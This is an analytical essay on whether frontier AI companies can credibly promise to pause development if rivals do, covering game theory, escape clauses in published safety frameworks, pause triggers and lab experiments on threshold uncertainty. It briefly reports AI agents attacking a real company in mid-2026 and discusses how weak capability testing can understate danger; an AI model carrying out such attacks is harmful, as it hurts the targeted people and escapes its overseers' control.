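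Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would gain from leaving each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the other to do so. Expecting to meet many more times does not help, because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate, so the shooter would almost certainly escape punishment.

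*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalised the point. In Powell's model, two sides divide a benefit in each period, and either can fight to secure a share for good. Fighting destroys part of the benefit, so avoiding it always yields a surplus. Powell shows that deals break down when power shifts by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

Suppose two states that care a great deal about the future are dividing something, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The weaker state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, but from next year its chance will be 60 percent. If the stronger state fights now, it can expect 70 percent of the remaining four-fifths, or 56 percent of the original total. If it waits, the weaker state will be able to fight for an expected 60 percent of four-fifths, or 48 percent, and will never settle for less. The weaker state can therefore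 credibly promise no more than 52 percent, so the stronger state attacks now. If the weaker state's chance were going to rise only to 50 percent, it could credibly promise up to 60 percent, and the two could keep the peace.

A leading AI company is in a similar position to the stronger state if pausing would let a rival catch up. The rival may promise to stop once it catches up, but the leader can see that the rival will then have less to fear from it and more to gain by continuing. The leader may therefore refuse to pause, even if it would have kept its own promise. Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first gives an advantage, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. A company that pauses while its rival is still deciding gives up a similar advantage.

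The size of each step matters as well. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if small concessions produce only small changes in power, even though each concession leads to another, but they may fight if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, produces a sudden jump. In Powell's version, with war again destroying a fifth of the total, fighting is certain only if the chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points.

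If AI companies behave at all like this, some triggers will be much harder to honour than others. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is very dangerous, but that ability does not help its developer get ahead of competitors. A model that can do most of the work of building its successor might give its developer a lead that grows every month. A company that stops at that point gives up much more than some delayed sales, and it has to trust its rivals to stop too, just when they could gain most by continuing.

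*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states trying to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds.

Fearon was more cautious about how often the extreme case occurs. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he did not find them reasoning that this alone made peace impossible. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought such advantages more often leave fewer workable settlements, which makes other disputes harder to resolve. Similarly, a large advantage in racing would probably make a pause agreement harder for AI companies to reach well before it made one impossible.

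Leaders' interests can also differ from those of the state or company they run. Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses war because victory would help it stay in power, although the state would do better to settle. A chief executive who expects to lose the job if a launch slips has a similar reason to race, even if racing is bad for the company.

### The trigger is also a warning

In the calculations above, the trigger only makes defection more tempting. But the trigger is meant to show that a model is dangerous, and the danger may also harm a company that races.

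Suppose a company that breaks its promise by racing gains G if nothing goes wrong and loses K if there is a catastrophe. Let r be the probability of catastrophe that racing adds. Racing is then worth (1 − r)G − rK, so pausing is better when r is greater than G/(G + K). With G = 10 and K = 90, this threshold is 10 percent. A company that puts the added risk at 5 percent expects to gain 5 units by racing, while one that puts it at 15 percent expects to lose 5. The calculation includes no penalty or loss of reputation for breaking the promise, so a company that puts the added risk above 10 percent would pause even if it had never promised to.

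A company will accept more risk as the prize grows. If G rises from 10 to 60, the company should pause only if the added risk is above 40 percent. K also covers only the company's own losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cause total losses of 9,000 units, including 90 for the company. If G is 10 again, a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would pause at an added risk of about 0.1 percent, while the company would pause at 10 percent.

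Companies have to estimate r from tests that leave much room for opinion. Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to a model in May 2025. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-funded randomised trial. Given evidence like this, one honest company could estimate r at 5 percent and another at 15 percent.

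A company's estimates may also shift toward whatever lets it continue developing AI. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A company that gives in to such pressure can conclude that its model has not met the trigger, without ever announcing that it is breaking a promise.

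A company must also consider the danger that would exist even if it paused. Suppose a rival is racing and has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company's models would carry a 15 percent risk on their own. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 32 percent, so the company adds 12 percentage points by racing. If both are building nearly the same system with the same flaw, it might add only 2. The rival's risk lowers the added risk at which the company should pause from 10 percentage points to 8, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would wipe out the company's gain too. The company should therefore pause if the risks are independent and race if the two systems share the flaw.

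This is why someone can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still see little point in stopping alone. A company may even believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that everyone will be safer if it wins. On that view, racing reduces the total risk, and a worse possible catastrophe is a stronger reason to race. That belief might be correct, but it is also convenient for the company because it justifies continuing.

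### Whether companies want to pause if others do

New evidence of danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each side then prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects, so the main difficulty is trusting that the other side will cooperate.

Suppose the payoffs in the signing example reflected the danger as both companies saw it when they signed. The tests that reveal the trigger then show an extra 10 percent chance of catastrophe if one company races, and an extra 15 percent if both do. A catastrophe would reduce each company's payoff by 400 units, even one that had paused. The expected payoff from racing while the rival pauses is now 60 − 40, or 20.

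| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | +30 | −80 |
| **Company races** | +20 | −60 |

The company now prefers to pause if its rival does. It would still race if the rival raced, because −60 is better than −80, so it has to judge how likely the rival is to keep its word. With these numbers, it should pause if it is at least two-thirds confident that the rival will pause.

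But suppose the rival reads the same tests and concludes that the extra risk is only 2 percent if one company races and 3 percent if both do. For the rival, racing against a company that has paused is worth 52, compared with 30 for a joint pause. It is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If the worried company realises this, it will race too, so one sceptic is enough to undo an agreement that the other company sincerely wants to keep.

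Fearon thought that communication would usually be enough to solve a true assurance game, and found it far-fetched that a few states would fail to coordinate if this were their only problem. He notes Schelling's worry that each side's fear of a surprise attack could increase the other's, and Powell's later argument that this would not happen between rational opponents. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, and their leaders often talk in public, so on Fearon's view they should be able to coordinate.

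Talk is much less useful if some of the companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fearon's model of bargaining before a war, the other side learns nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice, because a state will say whatever gets it the better deal. When the heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, a company had reason to join in whether it wanted to stop or hoped the others would stop without it. The training delays that OpenAI and Anthropic later accepted are better evidence, because the companies gave something up.

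Karnofsky had argued in February that the prisoner's dilemma does not describe the situation. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", though he doesn't name them and allows that this could change. He also says he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also sees a rival's pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky's claim makes most sense if these companies would prefer a race even to a pause that included everyone. A company in third place might feel this way if it thought the danger was small, or if it expected a joint pause to keep it in third place for good. In that case, there is no deal that all the companies want, and the situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Even well-designed promises cannot produce a deal that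 a necessary party does not want, though a law or a penalty might change what it wants.

His evidence is hard to weigh because he names no companies and was defending his employer's decision to drop a commitment. But one capable company of this kind would be enough to cause the problem he describes, and it would be surprising if every company near the frontier thought the danger was great enough to prefer a joint pause.

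*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. The winner's precautions determine the chance of avoiding a disaster. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

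In the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and one another's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, and more reason to take an extreme risk than a team that knows nothing about its position. The model does not include agreements to pause, so it doesn't show whether one would last. But an if-then commitment depends on testing AI systems and, in most versions, on telling outsiders what the tests found. A worried company may stop because of the results, while a trailing company may learn from them that it is close enough to win.

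## Promises that lapse when rivals do not pause

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival that builds the same dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To guard against this, an escape clause releases the developer from its promise, usually when a rival is not complying.

### METR's clause and two later ones

In its 2023 account of responsible scaling policies, METR suggested a clause that would let a developer continue scaling "in some scenarios" if it believed that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. While it continued scaling, it would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

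METR also wanted the developer to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The developer would have to make clear that AI systems, including its own, now posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. It would still have to test its models rigorously and prioritize safeguards.

METR named no outside judge of whether a company had exhausted the alternatives, but some claims would be hard to defend, such as a company saying it has lobbied hard for regulation when it has also lobbied against it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a complaint of this kind from Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments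 have yet to require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

Karnofsky's version of the escape clause, in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, is a single sentence about a rival that is "close to building more capable models than ours". He referred readers to METR for more detailed language, so he probably didn't mean to discard its conditions. But a company that copied only his sentence could abandon its commitment without telling anyone or trying anything else first. It could also do so because a rival was about to overtake it, whereas METR's language required the company to believe that the rival's work was unacceptably dangerous. Karnofsky hoped this situation was not imminent, since the few developers likely to build the best next-generation models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

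OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a more limited provision under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it

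- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The actual terms are narrower, because OpenAI could lower its own requirements only if the rival's model lacked comparable safeguards, and then only as far as the framework's conditions allow. But the terms are broader than OpenAI's announcement of the new framework, which mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework also covers a rival that has built such a system and kept it private. OpenAI would find that much harder to confirm, because it cannot test a model it has no access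 to.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival may be weak. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI requires safeguards that score 90 and a rival's safeguards score 20. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 25 and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival behaves worse, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once the first is widely available. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

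OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, but it gave no new wording for the marginal-risk provision.

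### When each promise depends on the others

The effects of escape clauses are harder to predict when several companies have them. Suppose five developers each promise to pause if all the others do. If one refuses, the other four can continue without breaking their word. If each instead promises to pause when at least three others do, four of them can pause without the fifth.

The lower requirement also makes a pause less fragile. Suppose each of a company's four rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of pausing and convincing the others that it has. The chance that all four do so is about 66 percent, while the chance that at least three do is about 95 percent.

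But both promises are also kept if nobody pauses. If all five companies are racing, each can see that its condition for pausing has not been met. Nothing in the promises would move the companies from racing to pausing. One company has to stop first, and it will be pausing alone for a while, which is what the escape clause was supposed to prevent.

A mixture of promises can solve this. If one of five companies pauses unconditionally, another pauses once one has, a third once two have, and so on, all five will stop. But if the second company waits for two others instead of one, the first will stop and nobody will follow. Companies would therefore need to know each other's exact conditions, which a general promise to pause "if others do" doesn't specify.

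### Assurance contracts and minimum participation

In an assurance contract, each party signs a promise that takes effect for all signers at once when enough have signed, so no one has to go first. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Five AI developers could similarly give signed promises to a neutral body, which would announce a common starting date once it had four of them.

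Every company might still decline to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variant, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays those who signed if too few others do. A company could then gain by signing even if it expected the agreement to fail. Neither kind of contract gives a company an incentive to keep pausing. Rivals who agree to hold back products may also have to worry about competition law.

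Treaties often have a similar rule, called minimum participation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven parties representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 listed countries, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it.

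A membership minimum can also discourage companies from leaving. Suppose each company that pauses provides safety worth 8 units to each of five companies, itself included, but loses 20 units by pausing. If all five pause, each gains 40 and loses 20, for a net gain of 20. If the agreement requires only four members, any one of the five can leave and still gain 32 from the others' pause without losing anything. But if one of the remaining four then left, the agreement would end and that company would get 0 instead of the 12 it gets by staying, so it stays.

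If the agreement required all five companies, none would leave, because leaving would reduce its payoff from 20 to 0. But any company that didn't want a pause could then prevent one, so the designers have to choose between tolerating a free rider and giving every company a veto.

The example favors the pause because it assumes that the company outside does no harm to the four inside. A strong rival could overtake them, though a weak one might not matter for years. This is a reason to count members' shares of the relevant activity as well as the number of members, as the Montreal and Kyoto agreements did. An AI agreement might require that the companies controlling most of the computing power used for frontier training join. It would also have to specify what happens if a member later leaves. When Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, the treaty remained in force for everyone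 else. In the example, by contrast, members stay only because they know the agreement would end without them.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doubted whether governments could agree on any such minimum. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he argued that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and cited climate as an example of how hard such agreement is.

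### What company heads have offered

Hassabis has come closest to a public promise to pause if others do. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as artificial general intelligence came close. He would probably argue for a pause that everyone else had already accepted, but he did not promise that Google DeepMind would stop.

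Protest organisers say Amodei also told a Davos audience he would meet Hassabis immediately and agree to pause if coordination were possible. If their account is right, he was willing to agree to a pause with one rival under conditions he thought did not exist. The organisers did not treat this as a commitment either, since they then asked him to make one.

Altman has offered less. In July 2026 he told reporters that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials, and he said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. He did not promise in either statement to stop if others stopped. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and in August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating across companies and countries (Fortune,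 2026). A company can want such tools without having decided to use them. When Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's essay in September, they were endorsing a slower pace, not promising to pause.

A campaign called Stop the AI Race has asked AI companies for the missing promise, to pause if their rivals do too. On 21 March 2026, dozens of protesters went to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask the chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, as Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. A second march followed on 11 July. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes the demand as a commitment to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". He admired its elegance and would not have joined a general protest against AI. Before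 the march, Trazzi, one of the organisers, also included China in the condition, asking companies to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" did.

The demand makes a pause conditional on rivals pausing but not on evidence of danger. A chief executive who accepted it would have to pause when everyone else did, even if no model had reached a dangerous threshold. Every major lab would also have to take part, so one holdout would release the others from the commitment. Trazzi's wording doesn't make clear whether "China" means its companies or its government.

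The promise could still be useful before anyone had to keep it. Executives often say they cannot stop because of their rivals. If all but one of them promised to pause if the others did, everyone would know which company was preventing a pause. If they all promised, none could use the excuse. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed, "I think we can enforce this". Enforcement would require a way to check whether companies had stopped. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing group Apollo Research, says in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that it is always hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab is sincere about pausing.

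### Whether the clause saves the promise or empties it

The best argument for an escape clause is that nobody would believe the promise without one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he does not expect a policy of this kind to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and that getting responsible developers to do so was never part of the idea. If he is right, a company that adds the clause gives up a pause that was not going to happen and makes a more modest promise that it might keep.

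An escape clause can make a promise to pause credible if the company wants to pause as long as its rivals do. But in the earlier signing example, the company would do better by racing while its rival paused. The clause would protect it from the loss of pausing alone, but would not give it a reason to keep its promise if the rival paused.

Critics can reply that some rival will always fail to comply. If a company has nineteen rivals, and each has the same 90 percent chance of pausing and convincing it that they have, the chance that all of them do is only 14 percent. Karnofsky himself believes that some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, which would make full compliance even less likely. If a clause releases everyone whenever one such company keeps going, the promise may never require anything, and companies could keep it while behaving just as they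 would have without it.

How much of a developer's promise survives therefore depends on the terms for releasing it from that promise. Under Karnofsky's short clause, one fast rival could end all of a developer's commitments. OpenAI's provision preserves at least some safeguards. Under METR's, a developer would have to tell the authorities that its own models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. It could then expect investigations and resignations, which would give it a reason not to invoke the clause casually. But it would have the same reason to conclude that its model had not reached the threshold, or to rewrite the policy first.

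METR's clause also assumes that such an admission would alarm people enough to make them act. By 2026 Karnofsky doubted this. He thought the wording was based on overestimates of how much tests would reveal about the risks and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. A company is likely to spend a long time in a position where it can no longer show that the risk is low but nobody can show convincingly that it is high. During that time, it could not honestly announce an immediate catastrophic risk. If a company invoked the clause in conditions like those of early 2026, he expected that nobody would be concerned or do anything, and that other developers would learn they could scrap their commitments as soon as it was convenient. He preferred an open revision, and Anthropic turned its safety requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

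People became alarmed that summer because AI agents had attacked a real company. OpenAI and Anthropic then each paused some of their training without an agreement that the other would. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither was stopping. Companies can evidently make brief, partial pauses without a promise from their rivals, so an escape clause matters mainly for longer pauses.

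Karnofsky had the same doubt about a company that paused alone in the grey zone. He thought most people would see the pause as crying wolf, though he allowed that it might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, depending partly on the evidence. Outsiders are unlikely to respond to a company that stops, or to one that announces it cannot, unless they too find the evidence of danger convincing.

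## What evidence should trigger the pause, and how early

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to stop, and it has to rest on evidence that other people will accept. These requirements conflict, because the earliest signs of danger are usually the weakest. How badly they conflict depends on what the trigger measures and on how fast AI is improving.

### What makes a good trigger

Companies published the first triggers with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing better ones:

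- The ability threatens society by some plausible route.
- Reducing the threat is hard. If a quick and cheap measure would work, developers should simply take it.
- The possible damage is very high, with at least a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a "substantial" chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to tell testers what experiment to run.
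- The ability might appear fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes some abilities that sound alarming. A model that was very good at fraud might cause heavy losses at first, but banks would then spend more on detection, perhaps using similar AI, and could limit the damage before it became catastrophic.

Of Karnofsky's six candidate abilities, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He was less sure about the cyber and persuasion abilities. He thought the case that the cyber abilities could cause enough damage was probably weaker, and that the best response to a very persuasive model might be to let everyone use it, so that rule-breakers had no advantage. An ability can therefore justify examining a model more closely without justifying a pause.

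He also worried about vague wording. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which could describe anything from a good reading list to step-by-step guidance. The vagueness mattered little while models failed even easy tests, but once models pass them, testers have to decide what the phrase means.

Karnofsky therefore wanted each trigger to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled experiment differs from the real world. But nobody would have a practical way left to find out, so he thought developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had it.

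### What the trigger could measure

Karnofsky's six candidates are all capabilities, which testers can look for before anybody is hurt. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Experts may have to work hard to find the most effective way to use it, and a company that wants a low score can try less hard. It might give the model poor instructions or leave out tools that customers will later add. If the company also interprets the score, outsiders may never learn how hard it tried.

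A trigger could instead be a level of estimated risk, such as a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophe. It can account for several moderate abilities that are dangerous only in combination, and for safeguards that make a capable model safer. But the analysts who build the estimate have a great deal of influence. If they multiply three uncertain numbers and lower each by a third, the estimated risk falls by about 70 percent. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that no one had published an in-depth analysis of how the ability described in any of his six tripwires would lead to damage.

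Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to specify. Legislators can choose a number, and inspectors can check chips and power use before the model exists. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and developers can stay under a limit by finding better training methods or by using more computing power when the model runs. They may also speed up progress without increasing training compute any faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, so inspectors who watched only compute would have missed the change.

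An incident, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, is the most persuasive trigger because people can see the harm, but it also comes later than any other trigger. If the first serious incident is a pandemic, a promise to pause afterwards is of little use. Companies have reason to hide smaller incidents or blame them on a misconfigured test rather than the model, so an outside investigator would need access to their records.

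The most cautious trigger is a judgement that the developer can no longer rule out danger. The developer then has to show that the model is safe, and development pauses if the evidence is inconclusive. A company can weaken this trigger by accepting poor evidence of safety, so it works only if someone outside the company has to be convinced. The trigger can also stop work on a model that turns out to be harmless.

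Designers can combine several triggers. For example, a compute limit might determine which models need testing, and a capability test might then determine which of those require a pause. This would reduce the number of expensive tests, but an unusually efficient model could stay below the compute limit and go untested.

### The grey zone in biology

A precautionary trigger applies at the start of the grey zone, when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low. If the trigger requires proof of danger, it applies only at the end of the zone, once somebody can show convincingly that the risk is high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance.

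Biology shows how wide the gap can be. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so developers could no longer cite poor scores as evidence of safety. That May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution. But written tests do not show whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the largest public trial of its kind.

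They recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no filters to block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory in four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

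Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the AI group did better on four of the trial's five tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

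In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect of AI might have been anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

People on both sides of the argument can cite this result. If a policy required a developer to pause unless it could show that AI less than doubled a novice's chances, the developer would have to pause, because the interval extends well above 2. If the policy required a pause only once somebody had shown that AI helped at all, the developer could continue, because the interval extends below 1.

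A larger trial would help, but halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many people. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. They calculated that with so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Trials are also slow. This one began in June 2025 and its results appeared the following February, when developers had already released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Even this trial was easier than the limit eval Karnofsky had in mind, since it simplified some tasks and did not require participants to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

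A precautionary trigger may therefore apply long before anyone outside the company is persuaded of the danger. This is a much bigger problem for a pause than for a filter on dangerous questions, because the company can add a filter without anyone's agreement, but if it has to pause it will want rivals to stop too, and they will ask for proof. Designers could require safeguards as soon as danger cannot be ruled out, and a pause only on stronger evidence. But the company would then keep developing AI between those two points, relying on safeguards that might turn out to be inadequate.

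### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

If passing some point would be a disaster for everyone, fear of it might be enough to make rivals stop. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in the laboratory for *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They had 400 students play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions.

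Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and another €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost a student 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Students first announced how much they intended to contribute, without having to stick to it, and then made their real choices.

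Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold and the loss bought enough chips. All ten did so when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the two versions where the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the 20 groups bought enough chips to rule out the loss. Sixteen bought so few that they were certain to lose the money, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent risk of losing it and also lost it.

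The incentives explain the difference. If a group knows the threshold is 150 and has 149 chips, one more chip costs a student €1 and saves that student €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, on top of the usual 5 cents. The whole group gains €2 from the chip, but the student who pays €1 for it gets back only 20 cents, so the group is in a prisoner's dilemma again.

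In general, if the range is R chips wide, a student gains by buying an expensive chip only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that R can be no more than about 15.8. To test this prediction, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, again with ten groups of ten students for each.

| Possible threshold | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
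|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 figures, so they probably come from the same groups rather than from a repeat of the experiment. The middle rows show that widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to stop every group from making itself safe.

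Better science might narrow the range in time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds toward a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Without a warning, 30 percent of groups contributed at least $120, the average threshold, compared with 40 percent of groups that learned the threshold was between $84 and $156, and 70 percent of those that learned it was between $108 and $132. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement in success rates could have been due to chance.

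AI developers have a harder problem than these students in at least one way. The students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody knows how likely each possible threshold is for AI. According to *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups do particularly badly when they know neither the threshold nor the probabilities.

The encouraging result about uncertain losses may not apply to AI companies. A student's fair share of 15 chips cost €6, and the smallest possible loss was €10, so avoiding the loss was always worth the price. Some AI companies think they might lose nothing by continuing development. Students playing once for about €30 are also weak evidence about companies with billions at stake, though a company would have the same incentive to let others pay for safety.

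Writing an exact trigger into an agreement does not remove the uncertainty about the real threshold. Negotiators can require a pause at a score of 80, but a model scoring 81 is barely more dangerous than one scoring 79. The students respected a known threshold because the loss followed automatically, but a company that crosses a negotiated line may suffer nothing unless others punish it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the real threshold is uncertain, an agreement needs a separate means of enforcement, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

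### How speed sets the margin

AI systems may also keep improving after a trigger is met. Suppose companies and governments need L months, say 12, to confirm the finding, halt development and verify that everyone has stopped. If the ability that the trigger measures doubles every D months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) during that time, so the trigger has to be set at 2^(−L/D) of the dangerous level.

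If each doubling takes 4 months, three happen in 12 months, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If each takes 7 months, the trigger can be set at about 30 percent of that level.

| Time needed to halt | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
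| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

A very low trigger will stop many models that are far from dangerous. Preparing to halt faster can reduce this problem. If capability doubles every 4 months, cutting the time needed to halt from 12 months to 3 lets designers raise the trigger from one eighth of the dangerous level to more than half, even if the tests get no better.

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months. A trigger set at 30 percent of the dangerous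 time horizon would give about a year's warning at the older rate, but only about seven months at the newer one.

These horizons come mostly from software tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. A doubling time for programming is therefore weak evidence of how quickly models are improving as laboratory advisers, and each kind of danger needs its own estimate.

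METR has also struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. At the start of 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If time horizons double every 4 months and a halt takes a year, a danger that begins at 128 hours needs a trigger at 16 hours, three doublings earlier. METR could not have reliably measured the trigger for any danger that began above 128 hours.

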